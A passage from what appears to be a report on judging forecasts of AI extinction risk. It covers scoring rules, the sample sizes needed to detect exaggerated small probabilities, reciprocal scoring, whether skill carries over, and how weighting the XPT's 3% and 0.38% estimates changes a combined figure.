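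The following calculation is this report's own. It keeps Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions but gives both forecasters the same questions. Let ε be the lowest probability G will state, here 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event. If p is above ε, neither gains on the other. If p is below ε, F gains about ε − p on the logarithmic score when the event doesn't happen, and loses ln(ε/p) when it does. F's average gain on the question is therefore about

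ε − p − p ln(ε/p).

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, this comes to ε/4. The average of the squared gain is also about ε/4, nearly all of it from the few events that happen. But only a fraction ε of all the questions have a true probability below ε, so over the whole set both averages are ε²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of about √N × ε/2. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations:

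Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2, so N = 4 × 1.645²/ε² ≈ 11/ε².

With ε = 0.01, that is roughly 110,000 questions. A full calculation for different questions gives about 2 billion (Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate), so using the same questions reduces the number by a factor of about 20,000. The Brier score does no worse here, since it needs about 8/ε², or 80,000 questions, instead of a trillion.

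Most of the 110,000 questions are still wasted, because F and G agree on 99% of them. If someone chose only events with a true probability below 1%, the averages would be ε/4 instead of ε²/4, and the number would fall to 11/ε, or about 1,100. (So few of these events happen that the bell curve is slightly off. After 1,100 questions F would be ahead about 93% of the time, and it would take about 1,400 to reach 95%.)

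For comparison, Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Answering 1,100 would be a lot of work for one person, but a team could do it. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, so separating two of them would take more questions than separating F from G. Still, a suitable test can detect whether forecasters exaggerate small risks.

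Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate small risks. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast near zero if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range. But as they say in a footnote, her expected score is best if she reports the average of her range. Suppose she thinks an event is equally likely to have a 1% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. Her average is about 0.5%. That is close to the high end, but it isn't an exaggeration, because if she were equally unsure about a thousand unrelated events, she should expect about five to happen.

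### Finding 300 comparable events

In the simplest case, a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If she was right, the chance of that was

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation is the same as the one for miles driven without a death. It gives a fairly good reason to think her probabilities were too high, but it doesn't show by how much. If the true chance of each event was 0.5%, there was a 22% chance that none would happen. Testing forecasts of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would require about 30,000 events.

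Finding suitable events is harder than doing the arithmetic. A forecaster could be asked about many unlikely events, such as whether a particular dam will fail this year or a particular government will fall in a coup. If she exaggerates those risks, she may well exaggerate the risk from AI too, but she may just know little about dams. Questions about accidents with particular AI systems would be more relevant, but many of those accidents would have the same causes. If the 300 events came in ten groups of 30, and all the events in a group either happened or didn't happen together, there would be only ten independent cases. The chance that none happened would then be about 90%, so we would learn almost nothing from the clean record.

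### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so their forecasts can be scored without waiting for events. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if several teams try to guess each other's answers, and each expects the others to aim for the truth, the natural answer for all of them is the most accurate one they can find. The XPT used this method for its long-range questions.

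In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. Researchers have also used the method to estimate the effects of Covid-19 policies, which can't be observed directly because nobody can see how many people would have died under a different policy.

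The experiment shows that forecasters try about as hard when they are rewarded for matching each other's forecasts as when they are rewarded for predicting events. If they have useful evidence, trying harder will bring them closer to the truth, and therefore to each other. If they have none, they can still agree on a wrong answer. Suppose most forecasters put a risk at 0.4% because they rely on the same misleading comparison, but another has good reason to think it is 5%. Under reciprocal scoring, she will earn more by saying 0.4%. A score based on events would eventually reward her for being right, but reciprocal scoring will do so only if she persuades the others.

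Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters may also find an easier way to predict each other. The XPT published its medians, so anyone in a new tournament could start from those and change them a little. The answers might then move closer together without anybody having learned anything.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores. It suggests testing how well forecasters predict which explanations others will find insightful, or which short-term questions they will consider most relevant to the long-term risk. That seems a better use for the method than choosing between 3% and 0.38%, because someone who can predict how her opponents will judge an argument has at least understood them, even if she turns out to be wrong.

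### When skill carries over

Anyone who uses a track record assumes that skill at one kind of question carries over to another, but sometimes it plainly doesn't. Colson and Cooke advise against testing experts on general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on such questions than other people, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

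Skill at short-term forecasting probably carries over to long-term forecasting if the same slow process drives both. That may be why Tetlock's specialists kept their advantage for 25 years when forecasting nuclear weapons but had none when forecasting borders. Some trends in AI are steady, such as spending, which Cotra forecast well, and some are less predictable, such as progress in algorithms, which she underestimated. Researchers with a good record on next year's models therefore deserve some extra trust about the next five years, but less about 2060, when the methods they understand may no longer be in use.

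Hinton's mistake about radiologists and the machine-learning specialists' mistake about METR's programmers both suggest that skill at forecasting AI's capabilities carries over poorly to forecasting its impact. Researchers can test impact forecasting separately, using questions that can be answered within a year or two, such as how many radiologists American hospitals will employ next year or what share of companies will pay for AI. A few dozen of these would test a person's grasp of AI's effects better than any number of questions about benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues similarly ask funders to support forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

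Inferring skill on rare events from a record on common ones is the hardest step to justify. F and G would have identical records on questions like those in the IARPA tournament, so we can't tell from a superforecaster's score there which of them she resembles. Good habits, such as looking for a base rate and checking that her answers are consistent, might still help her with rare events, but that is a guess about how she works, which her score doesn't confirm.

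### What the weights change

Suppose that someone nevertheless wants to combine the XPT's two estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 3% from the specialists and 0.38% from the superforecasters. One common method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. If the specialists get weight w, the combined log-odds are

w × ln(0.03/0.97) + (1 − w) × ln(0.0038/0.9962) = −3.48w − 5.57(1 − w).

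With equal weights this is −4.52, which converts back to a probability of about 1.1%. The table compares this method with a plain average of the probabilities:

| Weight on specialists | Average of log-odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| One half | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 2.3% |

With the log-odds average, raising the specialists' weight from a quarter to three quarters roughly triples the answer. Changing the averaging method matters almost as much as a large change in the weights. The plain average with equal weights is 1.7%, nearly the same as the log-odds average with three quarters of the weight on the specialists.

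A plain average makes sense if one group is right and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both groups are making rough estimates from much the same evidence, but it gives great influence to anyone who states a tiny probability. If the superforecasters had said one in a billion, an equally weighted average of the log-odds would have given about 1 in 180,000, while the plain average would still have been 1.5%. Hardly anyone can justify a figure like one in a billion, so the plain average is safer when some answers are that extreme.

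A track record could in principle determine how much weight each group's forecasts get. If the XPT's four resolved questions about AI are treated as independent, the specialists gave the actual outcomes about 65 times the combined probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who started by weighting the two groups equally would now give the specialists 65/66 of the weight, or 98%. But the questions are closely related, and if they count as only one success, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, and the specialists' weight falls to 74%. Colson and Cooke advise against weighting experts this way, because it rewards them for overstating their confidence.

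The weights change again if all 38 resolved questions are counted. The groups were about equally accurate on those, so each would get about half the weight. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to decide which past questions are similar enough to extinction to count, which is another version of the problem of choosing a reference class. Neither set is very similar, since the four AI questions were about test scores and most of the 38 weren't about AI.

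Weighting individual participants by accuracy wouldn't help either. In the XPT, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would barely change the average. Whatever the weights, the combined estimate would stay between 0.38% and 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to averaging forecasts of extinction because most of the forecasters may share the same biases. If both groups have made the same mistake, the true risk could be well above or below that range.
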